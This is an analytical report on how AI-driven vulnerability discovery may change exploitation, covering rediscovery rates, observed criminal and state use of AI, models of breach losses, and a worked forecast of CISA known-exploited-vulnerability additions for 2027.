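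The prediction of one exploit per version helps explain why Microsoft's disclosures rose tenfold in 2026 while known exploitation barely rose. Microsoft bundles its fixes into monthly updates. A computer without the October update is open to many of the flaws that update fixes, and an attacker needs only one or two of them.

### When a defender's find disarms an attacker

Rediscovery occurs when a second party independently finds the same flaw. If a spy agency secretly holds the Lantern flaw and a researcher finds it too, the agency can no longer use the flaw on servers that install the resulting fix. The agency loses nothing if the researcher finds a different flaw instead.

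Finding and publishing flaws can even help attackers. Suppose defenders fix and publish 1,000 flaws, and attackers use ten of them against owners who are slow to patch. If attackers would have found and used 50 on their own, fixing and publishing the flaws reduces the number exploited by 40. If they would have found and used only five, it increases the number by five. Even then, total harm might fall, because attackers can use a published flaw only against servers without the fix, whereas a secret flaw works against every affected server.

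The best-known estimate of rediscovery predates AI. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile.

Herr, Schneier and Morris found much more overlap in *Taking Stock*, published the same year. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. They were comparing researchers who searched the same popular products, often for the same rewards. Ablon and Bogart instead compared a secret collection with public disclosures. That is closer to what a forecaster needs, but with only one collection,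 they could not tell when two groups were secretly holding the same flaw.

The gap matters for how many zero-days an attacker can keep. If rediscovery is the only way to lose them, the stock settles at

stock = new zero-days found per year ÷ share lost per year.

An attacker who finds five zero-days a year would end up with a stockpile of about 88 at RAND's yearly loss rate, and about 29 at a rate of 17.5%. If AI-equipped defenders raised the loss rate to 50%, the stockpile would fall to ten. If AI also tripled the attacker's own discoveries, it would rise to 30. A spy agency that uses three zero-days a year could have enough in each case. Defenders would have to find nearly all of a patient attacker's zero-days before that attacker ran short.

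No comparable yearly rate seems to exist for AI discovery, so forecasters have to work from limited evidence. Two teams reported the same PHP flaw, PHP2Shell, on the same day in August 2026, which suggests that AI-assisted searches tend to find the same flaws. But PHP2Shell became famous partly because of that coincidence, so it is a poor guide to the average flaw. In Project Glasswing, Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, equivalent to about 1% of the 1,596 reports sent by May. That count leaves out any flaw that someone else had found but nobody had yet fixed.

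Hinton reports that some researchers already publish their findings immediately, instead of giving the software's maker about 90 days to fix them, because they believe any AI can find what one AI has found. If they are right, secrecy protects less than it used to, and the thousands of flaws waiting in Glasswing's queue are a real danger. But if they are wrong, publishing immediately tells attackers about flaws they would not have found.

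A controlled test could settle much of this. Suppose two teams search Lantern separately, and one finds 40 flaws and the other 50, with ten in common. The second team has rediscovered a quarter of the first team's flaws. If the searches are independent, the overlap also gives an estimate of the total, 40 × 50 ÷ 10, or 200 flaws. If both teams use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. The more relevant test would therefore pair a defender's model with the kind of model that attackers use.

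### Whether AI will use up the supply of flaws

Writing for Cisco Talos, Dontje (2026) argues in *There's only so much code* that the surge in discovery will end. Most of the newly found flaws are in old code in widely used products, which AI is searching thoroughly for the first time. Once makers have fixed that backlog and have AI check new code before release, the number of newly found flaws should level off and then decline.

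Talos draws its precedent from the format string flaw, in which a program mistakes a user's text for formatting instructions. According to Hinton, researchers recognised this type of flaw in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005 before falling. Talos expects a similar rise and fall now because AI is finding familiar types of flaws more efficiently and has not uncovered a new type. However, format string flaws follow a narrow pattern that automatic checks can catch, but AI is also finding mistakes in programs' logic that no simple check would flag.

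deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, shares the long-term optimism and expects software to become harder to exploit than ever. Google's security business, which deSouza runs, nevertheless expects a "critical window of risk" first.

A made-up example shows what could cut the decline short. A program contains 1,000 flaws that current AI can find. Each month, AI finds a fifth of those that remain and the maker fixes them, while new code adds 30. Discoveries fall from 200 in the first month to 86 in the sixth and 45 in the twelfth. They eventually settle at 30 a month, because the backlog is gone and AI finds flaws only as fast as programmers add them. If a better model can then find another 500 flaws, monthly discoveries jump to about 130 and start to decline again.

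A later search of curl, a heavily studied program, evidently found flaws that an earlier one had missed. Mythos had found one confirmed vulnerability there, and Anthropic's later scanner produced up to 15 more valid reports, though some of those may be ordinary bugs. New code could also add flaws faster than before, since FIRST's forecasters expect many in the throwaway applications that AI writes on demand.

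Attackers can also keep exploiting a flaw after its source code is fixed, because old versions keep running. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that 33% of the flaws CISA added to its catalogue in the first nine months of 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. KBY Technologies counted 93 such flaws by 27 November, while Talos had counted 94 from earlier years in 2025. Attackers therefore took up older flaws at about the same pace in both years, and the growth in CISA's additions came from flaws published in the year they were added. There is no sign yet that AI has made attackers return to the huge stock of neglected flaws, or that this stock is running low.

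Depletion of flaws deserves little weight in a forecast of the next year or two. Attackers use a small share of the available flaws, so the supply could shrink a great deal before they noticed. Talos may well be right about depletion in carefully maintained software over several years.

### What attackers have done with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. It let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone. A programmer had made a logic error by writing in an exception that should not have been trusted. Logic errors rarely crash a program, so older automatic tools tend to miss them.

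The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and says its discovery "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the attackers' own errors probably interfered with their plans, so it is unclear how much harm Google averted.

Google identified the exploit as AI-written because its code contained textbook explanations, detailed help menus and an invented severity score, which criminals seldom bother to write. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. The method also misses attackers who delete the explanations. Google's chief threat analyst, quoted by SiliconANGLE, says there are probably many more AI-developed zero-days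 than the company can trace.

Google's evidence on state-backed groups comes from their prompts to its Gemini model. One group with links to China posed as a security expert and asked for help finding flaws in routers. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits. Prompts show what attackers are trying to do before any attack, but an AI company can see only those sent to its own service, so it has no record of attackers who run an open model on a private machine.

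The November case went further. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a tool that Google found on a server its owner had left exposed. The tool continuously compared popular web applications before and after each fix to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it without human approval. The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets.

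Developing exploits from fixes fits the economic model because it lowers the cost of an exploit without reducing the number of unpatched machines. The tool's focus on popular applications also fits. The server also held scripts for removing backdoors that rival attackers had left on hacked websites. Attackers who compete for the same machines are short of targets rather than flaws, so another exploit is worth less to them than one would expect from the number of vulnerable machines.

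This discovery is stronger evidence of AI use than an analysis of code style, because investigators had the tool itself. But they found it only because its owner was careless, and a more careful group could run a similar tool undetected. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that these tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Investigators will therefore tend to notice crude, fast attacks and miss a spy who uses AI to prepare an exploit but carries out the attack by hand.

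AI may also have contributed to attacks on PaperCut's printer-management software. Attackers had exploited two flaws in it as zero-days in late August. After the flaws became public, security researchers used AI to produce working exploits within a day. Riley reports that a campaign four days after disclosure hit hundreds of organisations, and that its operators are believed to have built their exploits with AI. The researchers' success shows that AI could have produced exploits in time for the campaign, but the attackers may not have needed it.

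*High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports a broader measure from Rapid7, which found that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Investigators usually have the victim's logs and any files the intruder left behind, which would not normally reveal that AI had written the exploit on the attacker's own computer. If investigators recognised one case in four, the true share would be 32%. But AI can also appear in an incident without exploiting a flaw, for example by writing a deceptive email. The 8% is therefore a weak guide to how often AI helps attackers exploit flaws, though a rise would be some evidence that this is becoming more common if Rapid7 kept counting in the same way.

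Together, these cases show that criminals and state groups use AI to find and exploit flaws, but not how many of the exploited flaws would have gone unused without it. A forecaster should assume that exploits are already becoming easier for some attackers to develop, and look for the effects in data that do not require knowing whether an attacker used AI.

### Signs that would separate restraint from a delayed surge

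Exploitation counts for the next year can test the two views. About 200 of the 35,400 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 were on VulnCheck's list within 31 days. If the full-year projection of 96,000 is right, the second half will add about 60,600. Attackers would again exploit about 200 of these within the first month if the number they exploit is fixed, or about 340 if it grows in proportion to the number published.

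| Sign | Continued restraint | A surge |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs from the second half of 2026 exploited within 31 days (VulnCheck) | About 200 | About 340 or more |
| CVEs from the first half of 2026 exploited within a year (VulnCheck) | About 340, as the 2025 timing predicts | More than 400 |
| Flaws from earlier years added to CISA's catalogue during 2027 | About 100 | More than 120 |
| Flaws exploited in one version of a product | Usually one | Often several |
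| Exploited flaws that CVSS rates as complex to attack | A small, steady share | A growing share |

The second and third rows could reveal a delayed surge. Attackers might ignore the flaws of 2026 at first and return to them once better models become available. The 31-day count would then stay low while the later counts climbed. The limits of 400 and 120 leave room for chance variation.

The last two rows, on complex flaws and second flaws in the same software version, test whether lower costs change which flaws attackers exploit. High costs used to rule out exploiting these flaws, so their use should be among the first to change if AI makes exploits cheap. Their use could rise even while the total stayed flat, if attackers swapped one exploit for another. To measure this, analysts would need to match exploited flaws with exact software versions and exclude flaws that attackers need to combine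 in a single attack.

New sensors could raise any of the counts even if exploitation had not increased. VulnCheck could help detect this by publishing a second total that includes only the sources it already had at the start of 2026. If that total also rose, the increase would be hard to attribute to better detection. A flat total would be less conclusive, because the old sources may not cover the obscure software in which AI is now finding flaws.

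## Going from exploited flaws to victims and losses

Hinton notes that CISA's catalogue counts distinct flaws, not attacks or breaches. A flaw that a spyware company used against a single phone gets one entry, as does a flaw that criminals used against thousands of companies. If 244 of the 245 flaws CISA added in 2025 had ten victims each and the last one had 2,440, that last flaw would make up 0.4% of the count but half of the victims.

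A catalogue entry also doesn't show how long attackers keep using a flaw. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 991 of the 1,526 flaws in the catalogue in February 2026 had shown some exploitation in the previous 12 months, and nearly half of those drew attacks almost every day. Once attacks on a flaw stop, the chance that they resume within a month falls by about half after 30 days, by half again after 90 days, and by half once more after about nine months.

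### Expected loss from one flaw

For a single flaw, a rough estimate of the harm is

expected loss = reachable systems × share attacked before patching × chance that an attack succeeds × loss per victim.

The first of two hypothetical flaws is in a remote-access device that 3,000 large companies use. Ransom gangs attack these companies by hand and reach a fifth of them before the companies install the fix. Half of the attacks succeed.

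The second flaw is in a photo-gallery plugin that runs on 400,000 websites. An automated attack tries every site four weeks after the fix comes out, when 35% are still vulnerable. The 35% figure comes from Verizon, which found that share of detected cases of CISA-listed flaws still open after 28 days in 2025. Hosting companies block most of the attempts, but 30% succeed.

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) puts the median loss in US cyber insurance claims at $283,000 for companies with more than $250 million in revenue and $38,000 for those with less than $25 million. Few hacked websites lead to an insurance claim, so the example assumes that 2% of the site owners lose $38,000 and the others spend $250 on cleaning up. The average loss is then about $1,000 per victim.

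| | Remote-access device | Website plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable systems | 3,000 | 400,000 |
| Share attacked before patching | 20% | 35% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 50% | 30% |
| Victims | 300 | 42,000 |
| Loss per victim | $283,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss | $85 million | $42 million |

The plugin has 140 times as many victims but causes half the loss. A forecaster therefore has to decide early whether to predict the number of victims or the amount of money lost.

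The first three terms can be far smaller in practice. In the largest known PHP2Shell case, the attackers targeted only about 1.3% of the firewalls they had found and broke into 10% of the ones they targeted.

Errors in the four terms multiply. If each term could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could be off by a factor of about four.

The terms can also be correlated, in which case multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer. Suppose a product has 1,000 large customers and 2,000 small ones. Attackers break into 5% of the large ones, causing losses of $1 million each, and 20% of the small ones, causing losses of $50,000 each. The total loss is $50 million plus $20 million, or $70 million. But the average break-in rate is 15% and the average potential loss across all customers is $367,000, and multiplying these by 3,000 customers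 gives $165 million. The loss per victim has to be the average among the companies that attackers break into, which are often the smaller and less protected ones.

### How many breaches begin with an exploited flaw

Exploited flaws account for only part of the harm from hacking because attackers have other ways in. Verizon examined more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and recorded how the attackers first got in.

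| First way in | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% |
| Phishing, such as a deceptive email | 16% |
| Abuse of passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting, in which the attacker talks a victim into helping | 6% |

Exploited flaws, up from 20% the year before, overtook credentials as the most common way into breached systems. The share for credentials fell from 22%, partly because Verizon began tracking pretexting separately. Without that change, it would have been 16%. Attackers also abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, so many intruders who start with a flaw probably go on to use credentials.

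The percentages exclude breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. With those included, exploited flaws started about 28% of all the breaches. The share also varies by industry. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports 38% in manufacturing, 34% in education, 22% in finance and insurance, and 20% in healthcare.

The data come from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurance brokers, as well as Verizon's own investigations and public disclosures. Verizon calls this a "sample of convenience", meaning it uses the cases it can get. Verizon reports a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, but this covers only random variation. A breach that nobody noticed or reported usually can't enter the sample. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an outsider obtained data, so an intrusion used only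 to mine cryptocurrency on a server doesn't count.

Part of the rise from 20% to 31% may come from a change in how Verizon collects cases. For the 2026 report, it gathered more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which often rely on a single flaw. About 6,200 breaches in the sample began with an exploited flaw. If 2,000 of them were included only because of bulk collection, removing them would lower the share to 4,200 out of 18,000, or 23%. Verizon doesn't publish how many breaches bulk collection added, so a forecaster should trust the direction of the change more than its size.

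Dividing the 6,200 breaches by the 884 newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck listed in 2025 gives a crude estimate of victims per exploited flaw, about seven known breaches each. Using CISA's 245 flaws instead gives 25. Both ratios are probably too low, because most breaches probably never reach Verizon. Some of the breaches came through flaws listed in earlier years, which inflates the ratios, but this error is likely smaller.

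If the number of breaches through exploited flaws doubled and nothing else changed, the total number of breaches, about 20,000 in these data, would rise by 31%. The real increase could be smaller, because a short-staffed ransom gang that breaks into more companies through flaws has less time to break into others with stolen passwords. Exploited flaws could then account for a larger share of breaches with little change in the number of victims.

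### SharePoint and MOVEit

In July 2025, Chinese groups exploited zero-day flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, without needing a password. The first attacks compromised more than 400 organisations, and Verizon describes the targets as "hundreds of high-value networks". That number is far above the crude average of seven or 25 breaches per flaw.

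The attackers combined flaws in a chain. A forecaster who estimates the loss from each flaw in a chain and adds the estimates will count the same victims more than once, so the forecaster should treat the chain as one flaw.

The best-known earlier case is MOVEit, a file-transfer program. In 2023 criminals used a flaw in it to steal data from a very large number of organisations, then threatened to publish the data. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with at least two victims. They found more than 150, of which MOVEit had the most victims after adjusting for the number of claims each year. They estimated the economic loss from MOVEit at about $1 billion.

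Many MOVEit victims had never installed the program, but a supplier, such as a payroll company, used it to handle their data. In such cases the formula also needs a term for the number of victims per compromised system. Verizon found third parties involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. That figure can't be added to the 31% for exploited flaws, because Verizon also counts a flaw in a supplier's product as third-party involvement.

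The effect of campaigns like MOVEit may be visible in the insurance data. The largest losses in Verizon's claims study jumped in 2023, a year of widespread ransomware attacks through zero-days. But that year's data also include about twice as many claims on excess policies. Those claims are large because excess policies pay only for losses above another policy's limit. The jump could therefore reflect bigger losses, a different mix of policies, or both.

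More victims do not always mean a larger loss. Among the events that Henderson and colleagues studied, the 2024 failure of CrowdStrike's security software caused the highest loss, $1.7 billion, but ranked third by number of victims. A faulty update caused the failure, with no attacker involved. Anyone who uses data on cyber disasters to forecast exploitation should first remove events that involved no attacker.

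### Why an average of past losses misleads

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous losses make up much of the total. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4,667 events with known losses from 2008 to 2020. The average loss was about 160 times the median and higher than 90% of losses. The largest 0.5%, or about 23 events, cost as much as all the others combined.

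The size of a typical loss also depends on who collected the data. Cyentia's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses public records of incidents and losses. IBM's well-known average (2026) comes from 602 breaches, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

| Data | Median loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 38,181 US insurance claims, 2019 to October 2025 (Verizon's study) | $83,000 | More than $1 million |
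| 4,667 publicly known losses, 2008 to 2020 (Shevchenko and colleagues) | $108,000 | $16.8 million |
| Public records through 2024 (Cyentia) | Almost $3 million | |
| 602 breaches, March 2025 to February 2026 (IBM) | | $4.99 million |

Large losses are more likely to become public, which may explain why Cyentia's median is about 36 times the median in the insurance claims. Verizon calls its claims figures minimums, because policies have limits and don't cover every kind of damage. But it left out 31,502 claims, 45% of the total, in which the insurer paid nothing, usually because the loss was smaller than the deductible, and including them would lower the median.

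The device and plugin example underestimated expected losses because it used medians instead of averages. Among large companies, 2.5% of claims exceeded $22 million. At that rate, seven or eight of the 300 companies attacked through the remote-access device would lose at least that much. Their losses alone would total about $165 million, nearly double the first estimate for all 300.

Verizon deliberately doesn't publish averages, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that losses follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the loss by the same amount. The curve that fits the large companies' median and the start of their top 2.5% has an average of $3.3 million. For small companies, whose top 2.5% starts at about $1 million, the average is about $150,000.

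| | Expected loss using medians | Expected loss using estimated averages |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access device | $85 million | $1 billion |
| Website plugin | $42 million | $140 million |

The gap between the two flaws grows from a factor of two to a factor of seven. These averages may be too low, because the same method gives an average of about $740,000 across all the claims, whereas Verizon says the real average is in the seven figures.

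It is unclear whether the average cyber loss settles down with enough data, as averages normally do. Henderson and colleagues used the number of victims as a substitute for the loss and found that events ten times as large were only about 5.5 times as rare. If that pattern continues, each tenfold step up in size adds 1.8 times as much total loss as the step below it, so the average keeps growing as larger events enter the data. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) likewise found that losses in most industries fit distributions with an infinite average.

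By contrast, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, studied complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force, and concluded that the expected loss is finite. Police complaints may include few of the largest corporate losses, so both results could be right for their own data. Two distributions with thinner tails also fit Henderson's events about as well as the chosen one. Real losses can't be infinite, but the largest loss so far may be a poor guide for forecasting the largest one possible.

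A short record of losses is especially misleading when rare disasters make up much of the expected loss. Suppose ordinary attacks cost $2 billion a year, and each year there is also a 5% chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $7 billion a year. A decade has about a 60% chance of containing no disaster, which would make its average loss $2 billion a year. One disaster would raise the average to $12 billion, so either average would be $5 billion off.

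The average interval between disasters can also understate their annual chance. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion, about every 206 years. That interval is the average from 10,000 resamples of their data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. If there were only two results, one event every 20 years and one every 392 years, the average would also be 206 years. But the annual chances would be 5% and 0.26%, which average 2.6%, or one event every 38 years. A forecaster should average the annual chances, which gives a higher chance of a huge event than the published interval implies.

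Losses have also grown over time. The median claim in Verizon's study rose from about $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, an increase of 80%, while US prices rose by 23%. An average over the whole period therefore understates what a breach costs now. Using only the latest year is also unreliable, because a few large claims can move the average. For example, the insurer Chubb's average claim from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled in one year, from $2.2 million to $4.4 million (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). It is safer to take the shape of the distribution from many years of data and scale it to match recent medians.

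### Harm that leaves little trace in the data

Espionage rarely produces a recorded financial loss. A spy who copies a ministry's emails demands no ransom and interrupts no business, so there may be nothing to claim from an insurer. State-affiliated groups accounted for close to 15% of the breaches by outsiders in Verizon's sample, but Verizon acknowledges that it is less likely to receive classified cases. Data on victims and data on financial losses therefore both understate the harm from espionage, and the financial data understate it more. This matters a great deal when estimating harm from zero-days, which spies often use.

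Some thefts of information cause harm only later. Verizon's review of 2025 describes a state-backed group that had long-term access to the systems where F5, a maker of network equipment, develops its products. The group took source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. If attackers use those flaws in 2027, a forecaster may count the harm under 2027 and miss its connection to the earlier theft.

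Loss data is also censored because losses are discovered and reported late, so it understates recent losses. In the data that Shevchenko and colleagues used, reported events seemed to fall after 2016 in all five of the most affected industries, which they attribute mainly to reporting delays. Lawsuits cause a similar delay in the insurance data. Legal liability fell from 11% of known losses in 2023 to 4% in 2024, probably because many cases had yet to be settled. Of the claims from 2025, 60% were still open.

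When some victims don't report their losses, the victim count is too low, but the average reported loss can be too high. Correcting only the count can therefore make an estimate of total losses much worse. Suppose an attack hits 1,000 companies. A hundred large ones report losses of $2 million each, and 900 small ones lose $50,000 each and tell nobody. The true total is $245 million. Multiplying the 100 known victims by their average loss gives $200 million, which is 18% too low. If a forecaster learns from an internet scan that there were 1,000 victims and multiplies that by $2 million, the estimate is $2 billion, about eight times the true total.

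Counts of victims can also be too high. Ransomware gangs sometimes list victims they never broke into, and a forecaster who counts the names on their websites will include these. Verizon suggests such false listings as one possible reason why 48% of ransomware insurance claims involved neither a ransom payment nor the cost of restoring data. Other possible reasons are that the attackers failed to lock any systems or locked only unimportant ones.

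The most serious gap may be attacks that have not happened yet. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that most past incidents come from attackers who want money and gain little from destroying systems that everyone depends on. An attacker who wants to cause damage would target those systems. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of sabotage that costs $50 billion, and crime for profit never costs more than $10 billion a year. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is then $50 billion, regardless of how common crime for profit becomes.

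The result follows directly from the assumption that sabotage is worse than anything a profit-seeker would do, and a forecaster can't use it to determine whether the chance of sabotage is 1% or 0.01%. But it does explain why more data on ransomware would not solve the problem. Past losses make the worst outcomes look too mild, and the forecaster has to estimate the chance of sabotage separately, from what hostile states are able and willing to do.

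## Building the forecast and scoring it

A forecast that "AI will cause a wave of attacks in 2027" can never be wrong, because it doesn't define a wave or name anyone to count the attacks. Making it testable takes six steps:

1. Fix the outcome, the dates and the data source.
2. Start from the recent rate.
3. Adjust for how many flaws will be disclosed.
4. Adjust for changes in attackers, defenders and the people who count.
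5. State a range with a probability attached.
6. Write down in advance what would change the forecast.

### The outcome and the starting rate

The main outcome is the number of flaws that CISA adds to its KEV catalogue in 2027, according to the file on its website on 15 January 2028. The file's date matters because CISA sometimes withdraws an entry.

The catalogue suits a forecast because everyone counts from the same file. For August 2026, KBY Technologies counted 31 additions and SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) counted 30. Counts of all published CVEs differ more. For January 2026, Google lists 5,045, while Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) lists 4,283. A forecast question about disclosures therefore needs a specified source, such as the free dataset in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*.

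CISA had added 324 flaws in 2026 by 27 November. If it kept adding 1.28 a day, its pace since August, it would add another 43 in the last 34 days of the year, for a total of about 367. The annual rate depends heavily on the period used to calculate it. SOCRadar's 36-month average of 18.9 a month is equivalent to 227 a year, while the pace since August is equivalent to 466.

CISA added 152 flaws between August and 27 November. At the rate of January to July, it would have added about 97, give or take 10 or so. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so the three-year average is out of date. The forecast starts from 367, and the adjustments have to account for the faster autumn.

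### How many flaws will be disclosed

VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, and the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 by the next morning, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The projection of 96,000 for the whole year was therefore too low. Rosendahl put the end-of-September count at just over 70,000, so roughly 600 CVEs a day came out over the following six weeks. At that pace, the year would end at about 125,000.

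An earlier estimate, based on 96,000 CVEs for the year, was that CISA had listed 0.27% of 2026's new flaws by 27 November. The newer counts lower that to about 0.22%, which is more than a quarter below the 2025 share of 0.31%.

A rate of 600 CVEs a day would produce about 219,000 in 2027. Dontje expects discovery to level off once AI has worked through the old code, but nobody knows when. A central estimate of 190,000, with an 80% range of 110,000 to 320,000, allows for both an early decline and another jump.

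### What happens to exploitation when disclosures double

Growth figures are easier to compare if they all describe a doubling of disclosures. If CVEs grow by a share d and exploited flaws by a share e, then

growth in exploited flaws per doubling = 2^(ln(1 + e) ÷ ln(1 + d)) − 1.

In VulnCheck's figures, disclosures rose 45% (d) and exploited flaws rose 10% (e). The exponent is therefore ln(1.10) ÷ ln(1.45), or about 0.26. Since 2^0.26 is about 1.20, a doubling of disclosures goes with about 20% more exploited flaws.

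Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) and Forescout's *2026H1 Threat Review* (2026) give mid-year comparisons for CISA's catalogue. ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026) cites Recorded Future's count of 215 exploited flaws in the first half of the year. SANS (2026) gives a total of just over 40,000 CVEs for 2024.

| Exploited flaws counted by | Period compared with an earlier one | CVEs | Exploited flaws | Growth per doubling |
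|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (Forescout) | First half of 2026, year on year | +51% | +11% | 19% |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous half | +45% | +10% | 20% |
| CISA (Cisco Talos) | First half of 2026, year on year | +49% | +13% | 24% |
| CISA (Rosendahl) | January to September 2026, year on year | +105% | +37% | 36% |
| CISA (KBY Technologies) | January to November 2026, year on year | about +135% | +45% | 35% |
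| Recorded Future | First half of 2026, year on year | +51% | +34% | 64% |
| Google | January to August 2026, against the 2025 average | about +90% | +67% | 74% |
| CISA (Cisco Talos) | 2025 against 2024 | about +20% | +30% | about 170% |

The VulnCheck and Talos figures for 2026 suggest very roughly 20% to 35% more exploited flaws for each doubling of disclosures. This is an association over one year, not a reliable general rule. The last row shows that CISA's additions grew faster than disclosures between 2024 and 2025.

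The same growth in CVEs could also lead to very different growth in exploitation, depending on the kinds of flaws being added. Gamblin found that much of the growth up to April 2026 came from two organisations that assign CVE numbers. One of them, GitHub, published 4,313 CVEs in four months, up from 785 a year earlier, largely by giving numbers to flaws it had already listed under its own system. Numbering such a backlog gives attackers almost nothing new to exploit, whereas a thousand new flaws in Windows might give them a lot.

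The counts of disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities could also rise together because of a common cause, even if neither affected the other. Better AI models help researchers find flaws and help attackers write exploits. If software makers then used AI to remove flaws before release, disclosures would fall, but attackers would still have better tools.

The link may be much stronger, but the evidence is one reported figure that may be out of date. Cornelißen writes that VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4% in November. On 100,222 CVEs, that would be about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with 884 in all of 2025, and growth of roughly 60% per doubling. VulnCheck published the same 1.4% ratio for the first half of the year, so the November figure may be a repeat of it. VulnCheck's full-year count should settle this early in 2027.

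### Three models of 2027

The next table applies three assumptions to the starting figures of 367 catalogue entries and 125,000 CVEs, before any other adjustment. The middle assumption uses the 20% to 35% range from 2026.

| CVEs in 2027 | Exploitation does not respond | 20% to 35% more per doubling | Exploitation grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 367 | 333 to 346 | 294 |
| 125,000 | 367 | 367 | 367 |
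| 190,000 | 367 | 410 to 440 | 558 |
| 250,000 | 367 | 440 to 495 | 734 |

If disclosures stay near their 2026 total, the choice of model hardly changes the forecast. At 250,000 disclosures, the proportional model predicts twice as many entries as the model in which entries don't respond to disclosures. Neither extreme fits 2026 well, because CISA's additions rose by 45% when disclosures more than doubled.

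If entries grow 30% with each doubling of CVEs, 190,000 CVEs would lead to 430 entries. The period from August to mid-November provides a rough check on this rule. CVEs came out at a rate of about 174,000 a year, for which the rule predicts about 415 entries a year. CISA added entries at a rate of 466 a year, 12% more than predicted.

Some of that excess could come from attackers using AI, and open models may match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027, so the forecast adds 10% for attackers' growing ability. It subtracts 5% for faster fixes and better-protected systems. Defence has only a small effect on this outcome because the catalogue counts flaws, not victims. The central forecast is then

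430 × 1.10 × 0.95 = about 450 entries.

### The range and what drives it

Each input is uncertain, so the last column shows the number of entries when one input moves to either end of its 80% range and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Central value | 80% range | Entries in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attackers' output, apart from the effect of more disclosures | +10% | −15% to +45% | 345 to 590 |
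| CISA's readiness to list a flaw | no change | −20% to +25% | 360 to 560 |
| CVEs published | 190,000 | 110,000 to 320,000 | 365 to 545 |
| Growth in exploited flaws per doubling | 30% | 5% to 75% | 395 to 540 |
| Change due to defence | −5% | −15% to +5% | 400 to 495 |

The result depends most on attackers' output, which is also the input with the least data, and next on CISA's own behaviour. A change in staffing or evidence rules at this one US agency could shift the outcome by a hundred entries, which a forecaster who studied only AI would miss.

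The total would be about 210 entries if all five inputs were at the low ends of their ranges, and about 1,490 if all were at the high ends. Both are very unlikely if the inputs are independent. Each input's range extends above and below its centre by some factor. Squaring the logarithms of these factors, adding them and taking the square root gives the logarithm of the combined factor. The combined factor is 1.56, so the 80% range for the total is 290 to 700 entries. There is a 50% chance that the total is between 355 and 570.

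The inputs may not be independent, because the same AI progress could both raise disclosures and improve attackers' tools. If those two inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the range would widen to about 275 to 740.

The forecast should change during the year as new data arrives. At 450 entries a year, CISA would add about 111 in the first quarter. The actual count could easily be 20 or 30 higher or lower, partly because CISA adds entries in batches, such as the ten it added on 25 November 2026.

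| Sign | Raise the forecast if | Lower the forecast if |
|---|---|---|
| CISA additions, January to March 2027 | More than 145 | Fewer than 80 |
| CVEs published, January to March 2027 | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 30,000 |
| Open models on exploit-writing tests | They match GPT-6 Astra by spring | They fall further behind closed models |

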